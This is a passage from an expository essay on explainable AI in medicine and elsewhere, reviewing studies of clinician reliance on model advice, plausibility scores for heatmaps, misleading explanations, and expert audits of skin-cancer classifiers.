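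The result is less secure than it may look. It combines two groups, and in the smaller one, 25 dermatologists using a dedicated eye-tracking device, the gain of 2.3 points was not statistically significant. All participants also saw the explanations in the later phase, when they diagnosed the same images again. The researchers argue that doctors remember few medical images, but seeing the images a second time could still account for part of the improvement.

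The dermatologists may also have improved simply by following the classifier more often. In the 753 diagnoses for which the paper compares eye movements, they disagreed with it 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 86.5% on the test set the images came from, higher than the dermatologists' average, so agreeing with it more would tend to raise their score. If so, the same explanations could lower their score when the model is flawed, but neither study tested this by planting a spurious feature.

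Heatmaps have done no better in a comparable test. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions, and to 88.5% with SmoothGrad heatmaps added, but the further gain was not significant.

Laypeople sometimes benefit more clearly from explanations. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 Mechanical Turk workers to classify written radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. This may be partly because reading a report takes less medical knowledge than reading a scan.

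### Coarse explanations, ignorance of AI, or trust

Experts with the right knowledge may still follow a flawed model because the explanation is too vague, because they don't know how models go wrong, or because they trust the advice. The evidence is strongest for trust, because experts follow bad advice even when it comes with no explanation. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings, which they believed came from an AI system but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

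| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. These errors were not caused by a coarse heatmap. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, too, most of the harm came from the biased advice itself, and the heatmaps changed little.

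Following such advice can be reasonable, since a radiologist who has seen ten correct suggestions in a row has some reason to expect the next one to be correct. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan in which experts who saw a system's correct answers first trusted it more than experts who saw its errors first. The order didn't affect novices, who overestimated the system's accuracy even after seeing several mistakes.

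Experts may also reject bad advice without using the explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 19 intensive-care doctors as they treated a mannequin. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation with four explanations, and could then change their doses. Their gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself.

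The doctors' final doses of the blood-pressure drug were much further from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones, so the doctors seem to have recognized dangerous doses. They rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 out of 4 overall, but their ratings of individual explanations did not match how much they had looked at each one. The study had too few doctors to rule out a modest increase in attention to the explanations. Still, their behaviour resembles that of the people in the income experiment, who mostly judged the prediction rather than the reason given for it.

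Doctors' approval of explanations is not good evidence that explanations help them find errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of ten nuclear medicine radiologists, found that all three kinds of explanation it tested made them more willing to adopt a simulated AI system. If explanations mainly make doctors more willing to adopt a model, they could make its errors harder to catch.

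Ignorance of AI is another plausible cause. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of the participants in the study by Jabbour and colleagues did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Someone who has never heard of a model using age as a shortcut may see highlighted bones and assume that the heatmap is slightly off, or that the model has found something subtle. Jabbour attributes the difficulty to communication, since a clinician has to understand both what a heatmap is and what this one conveys. Researchers could separate these causes by telling half of the clinicians about the possible bias, then giving half of each group the sentence "this prediction is based mainly on the patient's age" instead of the heatmap.

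A clinician who relies on a model has to commit to a diagnosis, and a confident suggestion from a usually accurate system is hard to ignore. An auditor doesn't face that pressure and can take the label as given and ask only what produced it, as dermatologists did in an audit of five skin classifiers described in a later section. Experts may well notice more bad reasons when auditing, but the studies of reliance can't confirm this.

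Experts who use a model for long enough can also learn some of what an auditor wants to know. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 interview study about chest X-rays, radiologists described learning which findings their system tends to get wrong and checking those more carefully. Less experienced X-ray readers tended to rely on the system more, while highly experienced ones used it mainly to confirm their own opinion. A radiologist can learn a model's weak spots this way without understanding its reasons, but only for the kinds of error that come to light in their own hospital.

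## When agreement with an expert is the wrong test

Examining explanations one by one takes a lot of an expert's time, so many researchers instead ask experts to mark the important features once. A program then scores each explanation's plausibility by how closely it matches the marks. If the score were a good test of a model, a practitioner with an ornithologist's marks could run the program and reject any model that scored badly, without any of the ornithologist's knowledge.

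### Scoring a heatmap

A standard score for pictures is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a heatmap divides a photograph of a Marsh Wren into 196 cells, and the bird fills 40 of them. An ornithologist marks the 10 cells that contain the white eyebrow and the streaked back. The practitioner counts the heatmap's 20 brightest cells as highlighted, and 6 of these are among the ornithologist's 10. If $M$ is the highlighted region and $R$ is the marked one, then

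$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap R|}{|M\cup R|}=\frac{6}{20+10-6}=0.25$$

A score of 1 would mean that the regions were identical, and 0 that they did not touch.

Suppose a second heatmap highlights all 40 cells of the bird and nothing else. It includes all 10 marked cells, so its score is 10/40, which is also 0.25. The two heatmaps get the same score even though the first covers part of the field marks along with some cells outside them, and the second is the vague picture of a whole bird from which the novice learned nothing. The score also depends on choices unrelated to the model. If the ornithologist had outlined the whole bird, the second heatmap would have scored a perfect 1. If the practitioner had counted only the 10 brightest cells of the first heatmap, and 5 of them had been in the marked region, its score would have risen to 0.33.

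Researchers score text in much the same way. For HateExplain, a collection of online posts, people highlighted the words that justified their decision about each post. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists IoU among the measures that compare a model's highlighted words with the ones people highlighted. It adds that such measures may not suit explanations written in sentences, because these have no marked answer for comparison.

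Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, cite a review of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 (37.6%) measured plausibility, more than measured any of the review's other eleven criteria. In another study they cite, 8 of 25 machine learning practitioners chose an explanation method for its plausibility.

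### Three causes of a low score

If a classifier recognizes cats by the grass around them, an accurate heatmap will highlight grass. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses this example to show that a plausibility score can penalize an explanation method for being right. But a heatmap might also highlight grass because the method is bad, when the classifier was really using the cat's ears. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, set out the combinations:

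| Model uses features that people expect | Explanation is faithful | Plausibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | High |
| Yes | No | Low |
| No | Yes | Low |
| No | No | Uncertain |

High scores are ambiguous too, because of the case in the last row. An unfaithful method that traced the outlines of objects would produce a reassuring heatmap for the cat classifier, whatever features the classifier used.

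Wang and Wang demonstrate the third row with a model whose workings they knew exactly, a linear model that recognized handwritten digits by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. They scored its explanations with the Pointing Game, which checks whether the pixel that contributed most lies inside a box around the digit. They then changed the weights for the top left pixel so that it contributed the most to the score of every digit. All ten digits' scores rose by the same amount, so the model gave the same labels as before and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but its Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0%.

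Both explanations were faithful in the sense that they correctly reported each pixel's contribution. But a person could reasonably object to the second one, because a pixel that helps every digit equally is no reason to choose a 7 over a 1, so an explanation of that choice should leave it out. The experiment therefore shows that plausibility scores can change drastically for no good reason, and that "what the model relies on" can mean more than one thing.

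In their other demonstration, Wang and Wang used an untrained image network, VGG-16. With random weights, it labelled 0.102% of photographs correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among a thousand classes. They then made changes to the photographs that were too slight for people to notice but pushed the network towards the right label. Its accuracy rose to 99.956%, compared with 72.230% for a trained network on ordinary photographs. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted the objects neatly for the trained network but not for the untrained one. The untrained network was probably responding to something no person would look for, but someone who saw only its heatmaps might blame Grad-CAM.

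The third cause of a low score is that the expert's marks are incomplete or show only one of several good answers. The two bird networks of Pazzani and colleagues each used one of two genuine field marks, so a faithful heatmap for either network would lose points for omitting the other mark. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), which scores heatmaps of medical images against the outlines of lesions, suggests adding more levels of marking, including indirect clues in the surrounding tissue. This would help with clues the experts know about.

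*Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (2024) tries to go beyond the experts' list by letting a model learn additional "unknown" concepts. It shows two images that the model diagnosed correctly with the extra concepts and incorrectly without them. The researchers picked these images because the extra concepts had helped, so the examples do not show how often experts' lists fall short. The model labels its new concepts only "C1" and "C2", so a doctor would still have to work out whether they are signs of disease or quirks of the scanner.

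Some tasks may have no complete list of correct reasons. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that people who judge whether a post is hate speech have different backgrounds and values, and may choose different labels for different reasons. Scoring a model against the words one person highlighted treats everyone else's reasons as mistakes. The paper also objects that researchers often ignore the expertise of whoever judges an explanation.

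### Misleading explanations

Jin, Li and Hamarneh conclude that researchers should stop using plausibility to evaluate or improve explanation methods. They compare an explanation method to a telescope or an MRI scanner, which should show what is there whether or not anyone expected it.

They also argue that plausibility is a poor guide to whether people can understand an explanation. Suppose a heatmap for a picture of a bee highlights a patch beside the insect. The viewer may not know how to interpret it. If the explanation adds that the patch is a flower, the viewer understands that the classifier uses flowers to recognize bees, although the reason is no more plausible than before.

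Jin and colleagues also make a weaker argument. They use a causal diagram to show that plausibility and faithfulness are independent once the explanation is given, and conclude that one can't indicate the other. For a single heatmap, this is nearly true by definition, because plausibility compares the heatmap with the expert's marks and faithfulness compares it with the network. But across many heatmaps, the two scores may well rise and fall together, and they will tend to whenever the network uses the features the expert marked.

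Their main worry is about what they call misleading explanations, which are plausible explanations of wrong predictions. When someone compares several explanation methods on the same finished model, the model's errors stay the same. Choosing the method with the most plausible explanations therefore tends to make those errors look more reasonable. (They do not count implausible explanations of correct predictions as misleading, because these may reveal a bias or a discovery.)

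One study used five networks that graded brain tumours from MRI scans with an average accuracy of about 89%. It applied 16 heatmap methods and measured plausibility as the share of the highlighted area that fell inside the tumour, as outlined by people. The methods with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations.

This is partly arithmetic, because a method that puts more of its colour inside the tumour on every scan will also do so on the scans that the network gets wrong. A method could avoid this only if its heatmaps became less plausible when the network made a mistake, but an earlier study by the same researchers found no significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions. The 16 methods also differed in faithfulness, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few methods to test whether the pattern holds among the faithful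 ones.

Misleading explanations do harm only if people act on them. The experiment with 35 neurosurgeons from the previous section provides some evidence on whether they do, because the surgeons also rated from 0 to 10 how closely each heatmap matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 in the 649 decisions where they ended up agreeing with the model and 3.82 in the 95 where they disagreed. Jin and colleagues take this as indirect support for the idea that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept a model's answer. The effect could also run the other way, since a surgeon who already thinks a tumour is high-grade will probably find a heatmap more plausible if it supports that diagnosis.

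An experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, which Jin and colleagues also describe, is a clearer case of persuasion. Explanations that hid a bail model's unfair features led 47 law students to trust it more.

### Why plausibility must track errors

Jin and colleagues prove that if plausibility has nothing to do with whether the model is right, a person who uses it to decide when to accept the model's answers can't do better than both the model and the person working alone. An invented example shows why. A model is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80%, and their errors are unrelated. The doctor accepts the model's answer when the explanation looks plausible, and otherwise relies on their own diagnosis. If this leads them to accept 70% of the answers, right or wrong, their accuracy is

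$$0.7\times 0.9+0.3\times 0.8=87\%$$

Any other acceptance rate would also give a result between 80% and 90%, so the doctor would do best to accept everything. Suppose instead that the explanations look worse when the model is wrong, and the doctor accepts 95% of its right answers but only 50% of its wrong ones. The accepted right answers make up 85.5% of all cases. The doctor rejects the model's answer in 9.5% of cases and diagnoses 80% of these correctly, which adds 7.6 points. The total is 93.1%, which is better than the doctor or the model alone.

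### An innocent mistake or a lie

Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued against plausibility in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, partly on ethical grounds. They write that people who ask for an explanation want to understand a decision, while plausibility helps an explainer who wants to persuade them. When the model is wrong, a persuasive explanation can turn an innocent mistake into a lie.

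In one example, a model wrongly classifies an invented film review as negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The first part of the model selects some words, and the second part sees only those words and chooses the label. Researchers have trained the first part to select the words that people would highlight. The error occurs because the first part has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and changing it to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction. But people avoid giving a country's name as their reason for disliking a film, so the first part learns to pass on "disappointed" instead.

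The highlighted word is plausible, and by the usual standard it is also faithful, because the second part of the model received nothing else. Anyone who compared it with an expert's highlights would approve of the explanation and miss the prejudice. Training rewarded the model for highlights that concealed its reason.

The information in a highlight may also come from something other than its words. Jacovi and Goldberg tested several models of this two-part kind by giving another classifier only the positions of the selected words. For one model trained on film reviews, the positions alone predicted the decision 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They note that this does not prove the model used the positions. But a person cannot rule that out by reading the highlighted words and finding them sensible.

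Language models that explain their own answers raise the same problem, because they give fluent reasons whether or not those reasons influenced the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues call these explanations highly plausible but "questionably faithful", and cite studies in which people found them persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) defines a good explanation as one that fits well with the recipient's mental model, meaning their existing picture of how things work. It lists unfaithfulness as a separate fault, so plausibility isn't enough. Its example is a bank that mentions stable employment in explaining a credit decision, although its model never used it. The paper also criticizes explanations that conflict with the recipient's mental model "without being clear why". On that view, a surprising explanation can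 still be good if it helps the person understand the surprise.

### What the score can still show about a model

Most of these objections concern using plausibility to judge *explanations*. Practitioners usually want to judge a *model*, and the expert's marks can still help with that. If the explanation is known to be faithful, the second row of Wang and Wang's table no longer applies, and a low score means either that the model uses unexpected features or that the expert's marks are incomplete. Wang and Wang say that a mismatch with prior knowledge should count against the model, and that the purpose of explanations is to find such mismatches. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise let users decide whether the model's steps are plausible once they understand them.

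Jin and colleagues accept that training a model until its explanations resemble an expert's may help it learn better features, provided the explanation method stays the same. They also propose testing whether plausibility predicts something useful, such as whether the model is wrong. In their earlier work on brain tumours, the correlation between the plausibility of the heatmaps and the quality of the model's decisions was around 0.3 to 0.4 for 16 methods. Even at 0.4, plausibility would account for only 16% of the variation in decision quality. It could help a practitioner choose which scans to show a radiologist first, but it would be a poor reason to accept or reject a diagnosis.

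This reply depends on knowing that the explanation is faithful. Researchers can read the contributions directly from a linear model, but they have only imperfect tests of faithfulness for a neural network. If practitioners can't establish faithfulness, they can't tell from a low score whether to repair the model or replace the explanation method.

When a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't match an expert's reasons, the expert's reasons may be wrong or incomplete. Wang and Wang's rule of blaming the model for the mismatch makes most sense in emulation tasks, where people already know the answers. In discovery tasks, the model may have found a good reason that nobody had listed. A plausibility score would be equally low for a discovery and for an artefact such as a hospital tag, so telling them apart takes evidence beyond the score and the highlighted features. It helps to have an outcome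 that doesn't depend on the expert's opinion, and data without the suspected artefact. Haufe et al. argue in *Position* that current explanation methods do not address well-defined problems, which limits their usefulness for scientific discovery.

### "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review

*Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) uses 400 genuine and 400 fake reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. The genuine ones were five-star reviews from TripAdvisor. For the fakes, the researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to imagine that they worked in a hotel's marketing department and write a review posing as a guest. Their best classifier was 89.8% accurate. Three students who judged 160 of the reviews scored 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1%, and only the first did significantly better than chance.

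The word "chicago" counted most towards classifying a hotel review as fake. Chen and colleagues give it as an example of a feature that human intuition can recognize as irrelevant, but a few paragraphs later they describe it as a counterintuitive feature that might teach people something. Someone who has not stayed at a hotel may find it easier to mention the city than the street or the size of the bathroom. Ott and colleagues found that words such as "location", "floor", "bathroom" and "small" were signs of a genuine review, and cite psychological research showing that liars have trouble inventing spatial details.

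A list of expected reasons from experts on deception would have been partly wrong here. Earlier studies had linked lying to negative emotion and to less use of words like "I", but the fake reviews contained fewer negative words than genuine ones and used "I" and "my" more. Ott and colleagues suggest that the writers were trying to sound positive, as instructed, and to make their visit more believable by stressing that they had been there. A classifier that used 80 categories from a standard psychological text-analysis tool was 76.8% accurate, while one that used individual words was 88.4% accurate.

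None of this shows that "Chicago" is a good reason to call a review fake. Ott and colleagues tested the classifier on hotels it had not seen in training, so it had not just memorized facts about particular hotels, but every hotel was in Chicago. The two sets of reviews also came from different people in different circumstances. The Mechanical Turk workers who wrote the fake reviews received the hotel's name and website, and may have copied "Chicago" from there. In the paper's pair of examples, the fake review calls the hotel "the James Chicago" and the genuine one calls it "The James".

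Lai and colleagues, who also used reviews of Chicago hotels, point out that the word "Chicago" would mean something different in a review of a New York hotel, where it could be part of a specific comparison by someone who had stayed in both cities. The word is therefore a spurious sign of a fake review outside Chicago, but the habit of naming the city instead of giving details about the place might not be. One could test this by collecting genuine and fake reviews of Boston hotels, ideally from people who had not seen the hotels' websites. If "Boston" turned out to be a sign of a fake, that would support the theory about missing details. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the pattern reflects how people write fake reviews or how the researchers collected them.

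### Knee pain and chess

The evidence is stronger when the outcome is independent of the experts. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) examines why Black patients report more knee pain than white patients, even when radiologists grade the arthritis damage in their X-rays as equally severe. The additional pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the standard grade may miss something inside it.

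Researchers trained a neural network on knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported instead of the grade that radiologists gave. The standard grade accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and white patients, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. A network trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades would have learned to leave out whatever the grades leave out. Scoring the network's explanations against the features that radiologists grade would likewise have counted any new sign of pain as a fault.

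Patients' reports of pain make this more than a disagreement between a network and some radiologists, but they do not rule out every artefact. A network could, for example, infer from some trace in an X-ray that the patient was Black, and predict more pain for that reason. It would then account for part of the difference in pain without having found anything wrong with the knee. To exclude this, one can check whether the predictions also track pain among patients of the same race, or between the two knees of one patient. Even if the X-rays contain a real sign of pain that the grade omits, a radiologist cannot learn what the sign is from a better prediction alone.

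In chess, people have tried to learn the unfamiliar reasons themselves. The program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns in its internal activity that might correspond to concepts human players lack. They kept a concept only if it seemed absent from human play and another program could learn it from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and attempted new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

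Some of the improvement could be due to practice, since the study had only four players and no comparison group. The researchers also judged the grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's own moves, so a higher score shows that the players had become better at predicting the program. They could just as easily have learned to predict a program whose reasons were bad, as people did with the husky classifier. The evidence that AlphaZero's reasons are good is the games it has won, because the rules of chess decide who wins whether or not a grandmaster approves of the moves.

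## Stating the expected reasons first, or consulting the expert afterwards

Suppose a practitioner has built a wren classifier and can consult an ornithologist for one afternoon. Before anyone looks at a heatmap, the two could list the features a sound model should use. Or the practitioner could inspect the model alone first, then use the afternoon to ask the ornithologist about the findings. The ornithologist knows the same facts about wrens either way, so the order matters only if seeing an explanation changes what people notice or how they judge it.

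### Reasons found after the fact

People can come up with an explanation for almost any heatmap. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing programs that researchers had based on heatmaps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. One popular claim was about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. When a heatmap highlights a tunnel through the wall, the program seems to have learned to aim for tunnels. Atrey and colleagues flipped the wall so that the tunnel was on the other side. If the program had learned to aim for tunnels in general, the heatmap should have highlighted the new tunnel in much the same way, but it did not.

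Writing the idea down first would not have prevented this mistake, because a believer in tunnels would have predicted a bright tunnel and found one. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating a claim so precisely that someone can change the game and prove it wrong. They drew their own hypotheses from watching heatmaps, then committed to them before testing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, likewise ask researchers for specific hypotheses that a test could refute. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that a claim about the source of a model's fault should predict what happens when someone intervenes on that source. A practitioner who looks first can therefore still guard against invented reasons by testing their interpretation on something they haven't yet seen.

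Novices are easily persuaded by explanations of bird classifiers. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers photographs of birds with a model's predictions and explanations, but without the names of the species. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, the workers accepted 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With prototypes, they accepted 73.2% and 53.6%. The researchers call this confirmation bias, although the workers had no earlier belief to confirm, and some may have been inclined to say yes. In another task, workers saw four predictions for the same bird, each with its own heatmap, and had to pick the right one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, where guessing would give 25%. These workers could not have listed the reasons they expected, so the study can't show whether doing so would have protected them.

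The case for a list is clearer when a feature is missing from the heatmap. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heatmaps, reports that people may overlook an important feature when the heatmap leaves it out. Even a novice would have looked for a white eyebrow in the Merlin study's heatmap of the wren if a list had included one.

But expectations can also mislead. While preparing the study in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), the researchers noticed that they liked heatmaps that highlighted the words they would have chosen and were disappointed by those that didn't. They call this "explanation confirmation bias". A written list of expected reasons might strengthen this bias, since a practitioner who has ticked off the eyebrow may stop looking. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) argues that when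 an explanation contradicts a strong belief about one feature, it draws attention away from other features. An ornithologist annoyed that the explanation leaves out the eyebrow could fail to notice that the model uses a photographer's watermark.

It is unclear which bias does more harm, because the closest experiments tested something else. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), 713 people gave feedback on a model's outputs, and the order in which they saw the outputs made little difference. The participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) all recorded their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, and the paper does not settle when users should make up their minds. To compare the two approaches directly, researchers could give two groups of experts the same flawed models and ask only one group to list the expected reasons first.

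### What a kitchen should contain

*What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) compares expected reasons with a model's actual ones to explain predictions that are confident but wrong. In one example, a model labels a kitchen as a conference room, and the heatmap highlights a chair and the ceiling. Anyone who sees only the heatmap will conclude that the chair caused the error, but someone who has also asked what makes the room a kitchen will see that the model did not use the microwave, oven, counter or sink.

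Two groups of 300 crowd workers divided the work. One group saw photographs with a computer-generated list of the objects in them. These workers corrected the list, rated each object's relevance, and chose the smallest set that would identify the room. The other group saw heatmaps of the same photographs, named whatever the heatmaps highlighted, and rated its relevance. Comparing the two groups' answers gives a description of each error, such as "kitchen mistaken for a conference room because the model missed the oven". A program then flags similar photographs on which the model is also confident.

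To test the method, Sharifi Noorian and colleagues planted nine faults by removing objects from part of the training data. For example, they removed ovens from the kitchens so that the model would not learn to use them. In one set of tests, the method found about 60% of both the errors caused by spurious objects and those caused by missing ones. But 91% of the images it flagged for a spurious object had that fault, compared with 52% for missing objects. This difference isn't surprising, because faint colour on an oven is weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

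Asking people what the model should know raised both the share of errors found and the share of flags that were right by about 5%, compared with the heatmap task alone. The gain was modest and came from laypeople describing rooms they see every day. For a model that identifies wrens, the people asked what it should know would have to know about birds.

Neither group had to go first, because no worker did both tasks and the heatmaps therefore could not influence anyone's idea of what identifies a kitchen. Similarly, an ornithologist could write an uncontaminated list even after the practitioner has inspected the model, as long as the ornithologist hasn't seen the results.

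One of the planted faults also shows a limit of such lists. The researchers removed beds from every kind of room except bedrooms, which taught the model to associate beds too strongly with bedrooms. A bed would be near the top of anyone's list of good reasons to call a room a bedroom, so the list wouldn't expose the fault. It shows up only in the model's mistakes on other rooms with beds, such as hospital rooms.

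### Checking a skin-cancer model against a list

Dermatologists already have a list of warning signs for melanoma, the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) used this rule to check a classifier trained on photographs from ISIC, a public archive of skin images.

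Their tool, SemanticLens, examines the network's neurons, the small units that become active when certain patterns appear. For each neuron, it collects the image patches that activate it most and feeds them to a second model, which has learned to match pictures of skin with text. Averaging the second model's outputs gives the neuron a position $\vartheta_k$ in a space where written descriptions also have positions. The tool then compares the neuron with a list $V$ of valid concepts:

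$$a_k=\max_{v\in V}\big\{s(v,\vartheta_k)-s(v_0,\vartheta_k)\big\}$$

Here $s$ measures how close two positions are, and $v_0$ is the position of a blank description. A score above zero means the neuron fits at least one valid concept better than it fits the blank. The tool makes the same comparison with a list of spurious concepts, and a person can inspect the neurons that match neither list.

Dreyer and colleagues translated the rule into visible features, such as a ragged border for B and a blue-white veil for C. For E, they used a crusty surface, because one photograph can't show a mole changing. Their list of spurious features came from earlier studies and included hairs, plasters, rulers and red skin. The classifier had neurons for several of the valid signs, including the blue-white veil, so checking only for those signs would have given a reassuring result. But it also relied strongly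 on red skin and blue plasters as signs that a lesion was not melanoma, and slightly on rulers as a sign that it was.

The paper describes SemanticLens as operating without human input, but people had to supply both lists. In another test, Dreyer and colleagues examined how a general image classifier recognized oxen. Some of the neurons it used matched none of the prepared descriptions. When the researchers looked at the image patches, they found Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. They then added these to the spurious list for a formal audit, so the list of things to check came partly from inspecting the model. The features did affect the classifier, which ranked "ox" among its top five answers for more than half of a set of generated pictures that showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox.

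Finding the bad neurons was not enough to repair the skin classifier. The researchers removed 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer, but adding a red tint to images of harmless lesions still cut accuracy by more than 20%. The network was probably also detecting redness with neurons that the tool had not labelled as red skin. The classifier became much less sensitive to the tint only after they removed the affected images from the training data, pasted artefacts onto others at random, and retrained it.

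### Building the list into training

Practitioners can also use expected reasons while they train a model. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, add a penalty for wrong reasons to the usual penalty for wrong answers:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\underbrace{L\big(f_\theta(X),y\big)}_{\text{prediction error}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{L_{\text{expl}}\big(\text{expl}_\theta(X),\text{expl}_X\big)}_{\text{explanation error}}$$

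Training adjusts the network settings $\theta$ to make the total as small as possible. The first term compares the network's predictions for the images $X$ with the correct labels $y$. The second compares the importance that an explanation method assigns to certain features, $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$, with the importance the practitioner thinks they should have, $\text{expl}_X$. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

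In the ISIC images that Rieger and colleagues used, about half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch beside them and none of the cancers did. They trained the network with a penalty for giving the patches any importance. They measured the results with the AUC, which is the chance that the network gives a random cancer a higher score than a random harmless lesion. On test images without patches, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. Leaving the patched images out of training gave 0.88, so the penalty did only slightly better than this simpler method.

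Rieger and colleagues note that collecting explanations from experts can be very expensive. They instead found the patches with a program that looked for regions whose colour differed substantially from a typical white person's skin. In a collection with more dark-skinned patients, this rule might treat their skin as a patch and teach the network to ignore it.

They warn that wrong explanations will produce a wrong model. If an ornithologist's list leaves out a genuine field mark, an inspection based on it may raise a false alarm, which someone can investigate. A training penalty based on it could stop the model from learning the field mark at all. The penalty also makes the explanation weaker evidence, because it trains the network to produce the explanation the practitioner asked for. Rieger and colleagues partly addressed this by checking the trained network with Grad-CAM, which they had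 not used in the penalty.

### Asking dermatologists what changed

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) began with the models instead of a list of expected reasons. They audited five classifiers that help distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions. Two came from smartphone apps, two from academic research, and one imitated the winner of a competition.

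For each classifier, the researchers trained image generators to alter photographs of skin in ways that changed the classifier's output. They made two counterfactual images from each photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. If the malignant version had a darker mole and smoother skin around it, the classifier probably used those features. The researchers redesigned an earlier method so that the generator would make only changes that affected the output. They also discarded pairs that did not change the output or that had obvious flaws.

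Two dermatologists then examined the pairs separately. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which image had been classified as malignant. They first said which image looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. After each had judged 100 pairs, the researchers grouped the descriptions into a standard list to speed up the work, but the dermatologists could still add new descriptions. For every classifier, the researchers counted how often each difference appeared and in which direction.

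All five classifiers used the darkness of the lesion, which was the most common difference. They treated a darker lesion as more likely to be melanoma, as dermatologists do, except when ModelDerm classified images taken through a dermatologist's magnifier, a type of image that was not in its training data. Several classifiers also used recognized signs such as irregular pigment networks and a blue-white veil.

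The dermatologists also recorded features that DeGrave and colleagues could not find in the literature on diagnosis. Two classifiers were more likely to rate a lesion harmless when the grooves in the surrounding skin were more prominent. Hair, brown spots on the surrounding skin and the pinkness of the whole image also affected predictions. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin consistently pushed predictions towards malignancy. The generated images can't show whether the cause was skin tone or lighting, but either could lead to worse results for patients with dark skin.

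DeGrave and colleagues could test the finding about pinkness directly, because an image's colour is easy to change. They tinted 20,260 images and ran them through the classifiers. Making the images pinker shifted DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. They had no reliable way to change most of the other features one at a time, so the evidence for those is weaker.

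A list based on clinical guidelines would not have included skin grooves or colour balance, and a heatmap would have been a poor way to find them because these features can extend across the whole image. The blinding also made it harder for the dermatologists to invent a justification, because they didn't know which answer they would be justifying. In the income experiment described earlier, by contrast, people saw the prediction and its reason together.

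The dermatologists' expertise still did not settle which features were bad reasons. Colour balance is almost certainly one, according to DeGrave and colleagues. Brown spots are harder to judge because they appear in no established guideline for melanoma but can be a sign of past sun exposure, which raises the risk. Finding out whether they are a reliable sign of melanoma would require patient data.

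### Knowledge that experts can't put into words

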